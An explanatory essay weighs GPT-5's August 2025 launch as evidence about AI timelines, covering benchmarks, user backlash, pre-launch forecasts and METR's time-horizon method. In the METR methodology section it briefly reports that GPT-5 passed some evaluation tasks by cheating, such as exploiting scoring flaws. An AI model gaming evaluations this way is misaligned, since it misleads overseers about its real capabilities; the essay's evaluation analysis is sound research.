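# GPT-5's launch in August 2025 as evidence about AI timelines

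## What OpenAI released in August 2025 and how it was received

GPT-5 is a family of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, code and answer questions. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* that people had long used the name as a stand-in for the next generation of AI capabilities. Many users disliked GPT-5, and many reviewers judged it a modest improvement. Some observers concluded that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, was further off than they had thought. Whether they were right depends on how much evidence a single product launch provides about the pace of a whole field.

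### The models and OpenAI's claims

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was several models, whereas GPT-4 had been one, so two people who tried GPT-5 the week it launched may have used quite different models. A fast model answered most questions, a slower one called GPT-5-Thinking worked through harder problems step by step before answering, and a component called the router chose between them for each request. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit, and subscribers to the most expensive plan also got GPT-5 pro, which reasons for even longer. Software developers using the programming interface got the reasoning model in three sizes.

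On the same day, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, replacing five older models. These included GPT-4o, the fast and chatty model that most people knew, and o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described the system as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". OpenAI reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and in thinking mode about 80% less likely than o3's. It also said that GPT-5 with thinking outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). According to OpenAI, it had also trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to draw out flattery fell from 14.5% to under 6%.

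Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists that using GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). He also called the model a "significant step" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The day before the launch, he had posted a picture of the Death Star without comment.

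### Where GPT-5 led and where it did not

The natural comparison is with o3, the best reasoning model OpenAI had offered until then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) sets the two side by side, both at high reasoning effort. A selection:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics, no tools | 94.6% | 88.9% |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics, with Python | 26.3% | 15.8% |
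| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software issues | 74.9% | 69.1% |
| Aider polyglot | editing code | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| τ²-bench telecom | customer service with tools | 96.7% | 58.2% |
| τ²-bench retail | the same, for a shop | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| τ²-bench airline | the same, for an airline | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| FActScore | factual errors (lower is better) | 2.8% | 23.5% |

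GPT-5's gains over o3 were uneven, so people could find results to support calling it either a leap or a disappointment. It made about an eighth as many factual errors on FActScore and scored nearly 40 points higher on one of the three customer-service tests. But it gained 2.4 points on science questions and scored slightly lower than o3 on the airline customer-service test.

OpenAI chose the tests and settings for its own results, so outside results are stronger evidence. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) reported a new high across eight independent evaluations, but only at the highest reasoning setting, which used 23 times as many tokens as the lowest. GPT-5 also ranked first on LMArena, where people vote between anonymous answers. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract pattern recognition, it came second to Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. The Decoder's *Grok 4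 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives scores of 65.7% for GPT-5 and about 68% for Grok 4, which cost roughly twice as much per task. Grok 4 also led on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Coding was supposed to be GPT-5's strength, but its results varied depending on who ran the test. OpenAI's SWE-bench figure excludes 23 of the 500 problems, which did not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI also used a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its solutions thoroughly (the same prompt did not help o3). In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed to a separate run by the research group Epoch AI, in which GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On Wildeford's favourite test of research and analysis, GPT-5 led, but within the margin of error.

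GPT-5 was at or near the top on most measures, though its leads were usually small. Two years earlier, competitors had taken about a year to match GPT-4.

### Users

The angriest reactions came from people who already used ChatGPT heavily. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums. They used a language model to classify posts about a single AI model as positive, neutral or negative, and compared the shares before and after each release. After GPT-5, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release they studied. After the average OpenAI release, the negative share fell and the positive share rose, each by less than a point.

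Complaints of declining performance and inconsistent behaviour both rose, but much of the discontent was about the removal of GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o in the nine days around the launch. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the old model, and about 13% described dependence on it, mostly for work. Many users resented having no choice. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back, according to Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users.

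Neither sample represents ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, all posting under a protest hashtag, and Reddit's AI forums attract enthusiasts. Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the release. More fundamentally, user sentiment is an unreliable measure of capability. The one release in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' data with a clearly worse reception was DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, and much of that anger came from people who wanted to use the service but could not get through because it was overloaded.

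### Reviewers, sceptics and the press

Commentators were split over GPT-5, and two verdicts came to represent the disagreement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus titled his response *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, while the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* that "what we're getting is still phenomenal".

Lambert's and Marcus's essays agree more than their wording suggests. Lambert thought OpenAI had overpromised. He called the launch "a messy release", with mislabelled charts and bugs in the live demonstrations, and described the model as a solid step on the existing trend line and "nothing like a step change". He also thought GPT-5 made the case for an exponential takeoff in ability harder to defend. Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and perhaps a moderate quantitative improvement. They disagreed about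 future progress. Lambert saw no clear barrier and expected steady gains over the following 6 to 18 months.

Marcus argued that "pure scaling", the approach of improving models mainly by training them with more data and computing power, was a dead end. He said GPT-5 still failed in the same ways as its predecessors, at chess, images and sometimes counting. He attributed this to a failure to generalise beyond the training data, and cited a new study from Arizona State University in support. The argument is serious, but the launch adds little evidence for it. GPT-5's errors show what it could not do in August 2025, but not how fast such errors were disappearing. The diagnosis rests on the Arizona study and on views Marcus had held since the 1990s, so most of the reasons to believe it were already available in July.

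Other technical reviewers mostly reached conclusions similar to Lambert's. Wildeford called GPT-5 an incremental step on benchmarks and "meh" to expert testers, but very much on trend. The reviewer for the newsletter Understanding AI considered it the most capable model they had used, but not the breakthrough people expected from the name. The Center for AI Safety called it a consolidation of features that OpenAI had developed since GPT-4.

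Press coverage was gloomier. Obsolete's rebuttal, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, collects the headlines: New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains "suggest AI progress is slowing down", the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and the title of Newport's New Yorker article raised the same question. In Futurism's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Joe Wilkins wrote of progress "slowing down to a crawl". The University of Edinburgh essay *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* suggested that the router might be an admission that language models could not improve much further.

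### Three claims that commentators ran together

Much of this commentary mixes together the claims that the launch went badly, that the model was a small improvement, and that AI progress was slowing. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject another.

Few people dispute that the launch went badly. The router broke for part of the first day, OpenAI removed familiar models without warning, and Altman later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the rollout. But OpenAI could have had the same problems releasing a much better model.

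GPT-5 was a small improvement on most tests over o3, released less than four months earlier, but a large one over GPT-4, since OpenAI had by then added step-by-step reasoning, web search and far longer inputs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, granted that the launch was botched and that the direct jump from GPT-4o and o3 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but maintained that AI was making rapid progress. These views are consistent, because frequent small steps can add up to the same rate of progress as infrequent large ones, and almost three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4.

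The claim that progress was slowing is about the rate of improvement across the whole field, so a single launch is evidence about it only when compared with earlier models. New Scientist's reporter compared scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, on which GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points more. Obsolete replied that no model can gain another 42 points from 86 on a test with a maximum of 100. It pointed to SWE-bench Verified, which still had room for improvement, and on which a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had solved 2.8% of problems and GPT-5 solved 65% (OpenAI's own set-up gave the higher figure in the table). Obsolete is right about the ceiling, but its counterexample is biased in the opposite direction, because a test that early models almost completely fail leaves the most room for a dramatic rise. A measure without a fixed ceiling would be better. One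 candidate is the length of task that a model can complete, and both Lambert and Wildeford found GPT-5 in line with the trend on that measure.

Marcus noted that on Polymarket, a prediction market, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The drop was easy to misread because traders were comparing OpenAI with its rivals. The odds would also have fallen if every company had been speeding up and Google had been speeding up most.

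### From a reception to a forecast

A person's *timelines* are their probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Wildeford's median date for AGI, for instance, was 2033, so he thought it as likely to arrive before then as after. People with short timelines expect AI to reach the stated level within a few years, and people with long timelines expect it to take a decade or more. Timelines need a stated level because someone can hold short timelines for AI that writes most software and long ones for AI that transforms the economy.

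The standard way to revise such a forecast is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Take two rival hypotheses as of August 2025: transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 ("near"), or it does not ("far"). Then:

odds of far to near, after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if "far" is true, divided by its probability if "near" is true. In an invented example, a forecaster starts at 60% for "far" and 40% for "near", which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She thinks a reception as poor as GPT-5's had a 60% chance of happening if "far" is true and a 40% chance if "near" is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, and her probability for "near" falls from 40% to about 31%. If she had thought the reception equally likely in both cases, the ratio would have been 1 and her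 forecast would not have changed, even if the model had disappointed her.

GPT-5's reception is evidence for long timelines only if it was more probable with transformative AI far off than with it near. Disappointment would be expected if AI were stalling, but companies could also remove popular models, break their routers and oversell their products if transformative AI were close. How much the two probabilities differ, if at all, depends largely on what people with short timelines had expected of a model like GPT-5 before they saw it.

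## What forecasters predicted before the launch

A likelihood ratio depends on what each hypothesis gave people reason to expect. People judge this badly once they know the result, because they tend to think an event was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The forecaster in the invented example gave a poor reception a 40% chance if transformative AI was near. Suppose she had instead made that estimate at the end of August, after weeks of gloomy headlines, and settled on 20%, reasoning that a field so close to transformative AI would surely have produced something better. Her likelihood ratio would double from 1.5 to 3, and her probability for "near" would fall to about 18% instead of 31%, even though she had learned nothing more about GPT-5.

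Someone with short timelines can make the opposite mistake by deciding, after the reviews, that they never expected much of this particular model. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, and they could dismiss any launch this way. The best protection against both errors is a forecast written before 7 August that gives a number and says what different results would mean.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a forecast in the weeks before the launch. He used the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, which tests what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. If a model has a time horizon of one hour, METR predicts that it will complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Some forecasters prefer the horizon at 80% success,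 which is much shorter. The *doubling time* is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. In METR's data, it was about seven months since 2019, but only about four months since 2024.

Greenblatt's median forecast for GPT-5's time horizon was 2.75 hours. o3 had a time horizon of 1.5 hours, and he expected GPT-5 to arrive about four months after it, long enough for one doubling at the faster rate, to 3 hours. He lowered this estimate partly because of early reports about GPT-5 and partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had scored lower than he expected. He also thought that doubling every four months was a fast pace to sustain, and that scores on METR's tasks might be too low for models with long horizons.

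He said a horizon above 6 hours, two doublings beyond o3, would change his mind. It would mean that progress in 2025 was fast, perhaps very fast, and he would expect that to continue. He considered such a result plausible but unlikely. A result below the trend would also change his mind, because it would count against scaling up reinforcement learning on software work as one route to faster progress in 2025 and 2026. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training rewards success.) He planned to look at several measures and wait two to six weeks after the release before reassessing.

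He had thought a jump was possible for three reasons. AI companies were still using relatively little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it quickly. OpenAI might have focused on problems that a model answers in one go, leaving easy gains on longer software tasks. Companies had also had trouble with larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If those failures had fairly random causes, a successful run could still bring a large improvement.

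By July he had already lost some confidence in this case. Anthropic's latest models had improved less than he would have expected if software training offered easy gains, and larger pretraining runs had not yet led to much better models. In the seven months since announcing o3, OpenAI had released nothing substantially better at software engineering. GPT-5 was therefore mainly a test of whether OpenAI in particular had easy gains left. Anyone who attributes all of their lost confidence in fast progress to the August launch is probably overlooking evidence from earlier models.

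Greenblatt also warned that a below-trend result would be harder to recognise than one far above it. Nearly everyone expected GPT-5 to beat o3 by some amount, and METR's tests can barely tell a 2-hour horizon from a 3-hour one. The problem is easier to see with his forecast next to some alternatives that start from the same 1.5 hours:

| Assumption | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| No improvement on o3 | 1.5 hours |
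| Long-run trend (doubling every seven months) | 2.2 hours |
| Greenblatt's median | 2.75 hours |
| Recent trend (doubling every four months) | 3 hours |
| Greenblatt's threshold for very fast progress | more than 6 hours |

METR later estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours. That interval excludes the 6-hour jump but is compatible with every other row. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* extended both the long-run and the recent trend to a horizon of one month, METR's rough threshold for economically transformative AI. The long-run trend reached it in 2030 and the recent one in 2027. So two people whose dates were three years apart could have differed by only about 45 minutes in their predictions for GPT-5, too little for METR to settle by measuring one model.

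The absence of a jump was easier to detect, but it should not have changed anyone's timelines much, because few people with short timelines had expected one. Suppose a forecaster gave a 6-hour time horizon a 15% chance if transformative AI was near and a 5% chance if it was far off (these numbers are again invented). Not seeing that horizon would then favor the far-off view by a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1.

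Even careful forecasters need a written record of their predictions. Greenblatt first set his July threshold at an 8-hour horizon, then corrected it to 6 hours when he noticed that he had misremembered o3's horizon as 2 hours. After the launch, he lengthened his timelines in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), where he described the very fast progress he had once thought possible as an 8-hour horizon. The discrepancy did not matter this time because GPT-5 was far below both figures.

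### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely known scenario that made a more dramatic prediction. In it, a leading company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This AI can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. A graph on the website showed the 80% time horizon growing superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. By one reader's estimate, the curve reached about 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 26 minutes, so the best models' horizon would have had to grow ninefold in under five months to match the curve. The reader called this strong evidence against superexponential growth.

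The graph, however, represented the underlying forecast poorly. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project conceded that it had drawn the curve separately instead of taking it from its forecasting model, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal had complained. The group had also found a coding error. It had meant each doubling of the horizon to go 15% faster than the last, but the code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. As a result, the curve rose too steeply in 2025, though it reached a similar level to the intended curve by the start of 2027. The curve lay at the edge of the range that the model produced.

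*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from the 15-minute 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It gave a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Counting from the start of April, this implies a horizon of about 29 minutes by GPT-5's launch, with a range of 21 to 48 minutes across the interval. GPT-5's horizon was 26 minutes, which is within that range.

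GPT-5's result easily fits a superexponential trend, but it is a weak test of one because a steady trend predicted almost the same result. Eli Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance and Nikola Jurkovic gave it 40%. In that version of their model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the two trends differ only from the second doubling onwards, and by August the best models had not completed the first.

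The starting date matters more. The AI Futures Project calculated that GPT-5 implied a doubling time of about seven months measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, and about four months measured from the publication of the group's model. These figures match the long-run and recent trends, respectively. However, the four-month figure appears to contain an error, because it is based on 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2. Correcting this gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months, between the two trends.

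The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that 80% horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The model is the fair comparison for judging what short timelines implied, since its parameters were public in April. But the group singled out that typical run only after results had started to come in. In April, two *AI 2027* authors had also cited the closeness of o3's horizon to the published curve as a point in their favour, although one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, added that it was far too early to call. By that standard, missing the curve in August was evidence against the forecast.

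*AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score the group accepted was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and this miss was not due to a coding error. A critic could therefore cite the SWE-bench prediction, while a defender could cite the same authors' time horizon prediction.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI. Their median dates were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. A model that fell behind the *AI 2027* scenario could therefore still have been on track for their median forecasts.

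### Surveys and prediction markets

Larger groups also made forecasts, but few concerned GPT-5's abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Most had five years' experience in AI or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best model reached 81%. *AI 2027*'s forecast for that test was also too high. On FrontierMath, the survey's respondents predicted 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

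Respondents who expected such machines before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Since a full year of results on several benchmarks did not clearly favour either group, one model released in the middle of that year was unlikely to do so.

A forecaster who doubted that benchmark progress indicates progress towards human-level AI could have predicted an excellent GPT-5 and still had long timelines. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. The strength of that connection is a central disagreement between them.

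Forecasters on prediction markets and forecasting sites mostly predicted GPT-5's release date, which they could do without any view of how good the model would be. On Metaculus, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) attracted 1,229 forecasters, and their last median was 14 August 2025, a week after the actual launch. *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), also on Metaculus, had 113 forecasters and a median of 12 August. On Polymarket, the odds of a release by 10 August reached 75% shortly before the launch, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*.

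Before the launch, traders priced OpenAI at 75% in a Polymarket contract on which company would have the best model at the end of August. This shows that they expected GPT-5 to beat Google's models, but not by how much, or how much they expected either company to improve.

One market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, was directly about timelines. Traders bet on whether GPT-5 would raise the site's odds that AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. The creator's rules, written before the launch, compared the odds at midnight before the unveiling with those about a month later. The available price of 11% dates from after the launch, so it does not show what traders expected beforehand.

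### Four meanings of "underwhelming"

Most people who called GPT-5 underwhelming had not published a numerical forecast before the launch, and the meaning of "underwhelming" depends on what they were comparing it with.

The AI Futures Project put GPT-4's 80% time horizon at about one minute. After 29 months, GPT-5's was about 26 times as long, which means the horizon doubled roughly every six months. But o3 had already reached about 20 minutes, so someone who had used every model in between had seen most of the two years of progress that someone switching straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have experienced at once.

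GPT-5 was a modest gain over o3, with a 50% time horizon about one and a half times as long after less than four months. Traders on Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* (2025) disagreed about whether this was slow. One calculated that growth from o3 to GPT-5 implied a doubling time of 6.5 months, long enough to count as a slowdown. Another replied that GPT-5 had more than doubled the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model less than six months earlier. A third pointed out that o3 had been slightly above the trend line, so any growth rate measured from o3 will look low. Their calculations are consistent with one another and differ only in their starting points.

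The name and the publicity set a much higher, though vague, standard. Altman encouraged high hopes with his Death Star picture, and his posts and an appearance on Theo Von's podcast helped convince traders that the release was close. In the press, *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) asked whether the "long-awaited" model could make OpenAI the undisputed leader again, and for how long. None of this was a forecast that anyone could score. Anyone who had shortened their timelines because of the publicity had good reason to reverse that change in August.

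Of the four baselines, only the trend starts from a rate of progress, which a timelines forecast needs. Forecasters still have to choose which trend to use. GPT-5's time horizon was somewhat below the four-month doubling trend that Greenblatt had extended and almost exactly on the seven-month trend, when both are projected from o3's 1.5 hours.

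## How GPT-5 compared with the trend in task length

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and, using a larger set of tasks, at 3 hours 34 minutes in January 2026. Compared with o3, GPT-5 looks like a slowdown on the August figures and like fairly fast progress on the January ones.

Many forecasts rely on METR's time-horizon measure. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites that remark as typical of how people treat it. Anyone who uses GPT-5's horizon as evidence about timelines needs to know how METR calculates it and how much the estimate can change.

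### From human times to a time horizon

METR first times people on a set of tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, a suite METR now calls TH1. Sixty-six of the tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person 30 seconds or less. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that does it (56 minutes). Another is to write a much faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies (8 hours).

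METR hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience and recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model combined with software that lets it run commands and use tools. The agent tries each task about eight times (six in more recent evaluations), because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff then look for attempts that passed by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the marks. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected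 many cases of cheating.

METR now has a success rate for every task and a human time to go with it. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to these points:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and METR chooses h and β for each model so that the curve fits the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, x is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 20 variations on one problem do not dominate the result.

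The same formula can be written as odds of success = (h / t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 138 minutes and 80% horizon of about 26 minutes correspond to a β of roughly 0.83. GPT-5's predicted chance of success is then about 67% on a one-hour task, 39% on a four-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. The decline is gradual, with no sharp drop at two hours.

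Finally, METR calculates error bars by drawing 10,000 random samples from its data and refitting the curve to each one. For each sample, it picks families of tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For GPT-5 on TH1, the interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, or from about half the estimate to about double it.

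Most of that uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. Two tasks that both take a person two hours can differ enormously in difficulty for an AI model. If METR happens to have chosen tasks that are easy for AI models, it will overestimate every model's horizon. Errors in different models' horizons therefore tend to be in the same direction, and Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon.

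### One model, two doubling times

In January 2026 METR published TH1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks, and new estimates for 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and o3's by 29%. OpenAI had released the two models 113 days apart, so the doubling time between them is:

113 days ÷ log₂(GPT-5's horizon / o3's horizon)

The table applies this to both suites. It also shows what GPT-5's horizon would have been if horizons had grown from o3's at the pace of either of METR's two recent trend lines.

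| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3's horizon, in minutes (95% interval) | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5's horizon, in minutes (95% interval) | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 | 204 days | 137 days |
| Doubling time of all leading models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| GPT-5's horizon at that pace | 151 minutes | 220 minutes |
| Doubling time of all leading models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
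| GPT-5's horizon at that pace | 193 minutes | 292 minutes |

A pessimist could take the 204 days from TH1 and say that progress had fallen back to the seven-month pace of 2019–2025. An optimist could take the 137 days from TH1.1 and say that the faster pace of recent years had continued. Much of this disagreement disappears once GPT-5 is compared with the trend from the same suite. It was 13 minutes short of the post-2023 trend on TH1 and 6 minutes short on TH1.1, and METR cannot detect differences that small. On both suites it was well short of the post-2024 trend. (METR calculated these trends in January 2026 and included models newer than GPT-5, so nobody had exactly these lines to compare it with in August.)

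Mixing results from the two suites gives a badly wrong answer. Comparing o3's 94 minutes on TH1 with GPT-5's 214 minutes on TH1.1 gives a doubling time of 95 days, which is faster than either suite supports. The choice of suite also affects how forecasts are scored. GPT-5 fell short of Greenblatt's pre-launch median of 2.75 hours on TH1, the only suite that existed when he made the forecast, but beat it on TH1.1.

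Even within one suite, two models released less than four months apart are not enough to measure a doubling time precisely. Suppose the errors in the two horizons have a correlation of 0.9, so that a suite that overstates o3's horizon almost always overstates GPT-5's too. That figure is invented and probably too high, since Thomas Kwa of METR has written that error bars are only "a bit smaller" for comparisons between models. METR's intervals would then be compatible with a doubling time of anywhere from 113 days to almost three years on TH1, and from 86 to 335 days on TH1.1. The estimates from the two suites, 204 and 137 days, each lie within the other's range.

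A longer baseline helps, as a Manifold trader had suggested. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5 in August, the 50% horizon doubled about every 126 days on TH1 and every 89 days on TH1.1. In a Redwood Research post two weeks after the launch, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, against 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. METR wrote that summer that capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend". So even on TH1, the older suite and the less favourable one for GPT-5, the horizon grew faster in the first seven months of 2025 than the historical average.

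The AI Futures Project also started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to get its figure of about seven months, but it used the 80% horizon, which had grown less. Kwa warns against treating the 80% horizon as separate evidence. The curve has only two parameters, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon, even if it hasn't become worse at anything.

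The January estimates of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 121 minutes for o3 also contain an error. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty term that made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. In the extreme case, where the fix lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% and left o3's unchanged, the doubling time on TH1.1 would be about 226 days, longer than on TH1. The true effect was probably much smaller, because the distortion was worst for models near the upper limit of the suite and GPT-5 was some way below it. Still, this error alone could have reversed the comparison, which is a good reason not to rely on it much.

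### Why METR changed the suite

Only 14 of TH1's 170 tasks took a person eight hours or more, so as models improved, METR had fewer and fewer tasks that could distinguish between them. For TH1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the number of long tasks to 31. METR had found that some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. It also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

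METR attributes the new estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a little to the software. The results for o3 support this. Switching to Inspect lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes on the old tasks, but on the new tasks its horizon was almost the same on the two systems, at 116 and 119 minutes. GPT-5's extra gain therefore probably came from the revised suite having more tasks that GPT-5 could do and o3 could not, or from luck in GPT-5's runs.

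The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for recent models, including GPT-5, rose, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall but does not treat the faster trend as a finding about AI.

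The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the long-run trend line still uses the old estimates for these first three points.

The additional tasks made some estimates more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But GPT-5's updated estimate is not noticeably more precise than its first, since the upper end of its interval is about 4.1 times the lower end on both task suites.

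### What a two-hour horizon meant in practice

The two-hour time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is easy to misread as how long GPT-5 could work on its own. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-5's chance of success varied widely among tasks of about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a separate coin toss, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than the roughly two-thirds observed.

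In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. For someone using GPT-5 in August 2025, trying again therefore often did not help. Two people with equally long tasks could also form opposite impressions of GPT-5, because it might succeed every time on one task and fail every time on the other.

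A model's time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR's contractors were skilled but, like new hires, didn't know the projects they were working on. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. An experienced programmer who tried GPT-5 on familiar code could reasonably find it much less impressive than a two-hour horizon suggests.

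In the comments on a critical essay, *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher guessed that doubling the time horizon might speed up work on long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2. The person has to step in half as often, but each time there is more unfamiliar code to understand and the errors are more complicated. GPT-5's horizon was less than double o3's on both suites. If the guess is roughly right, a model could be on trend and most users would hardly notice, which may be part of why GPT-5's longer horizon made so little impression.

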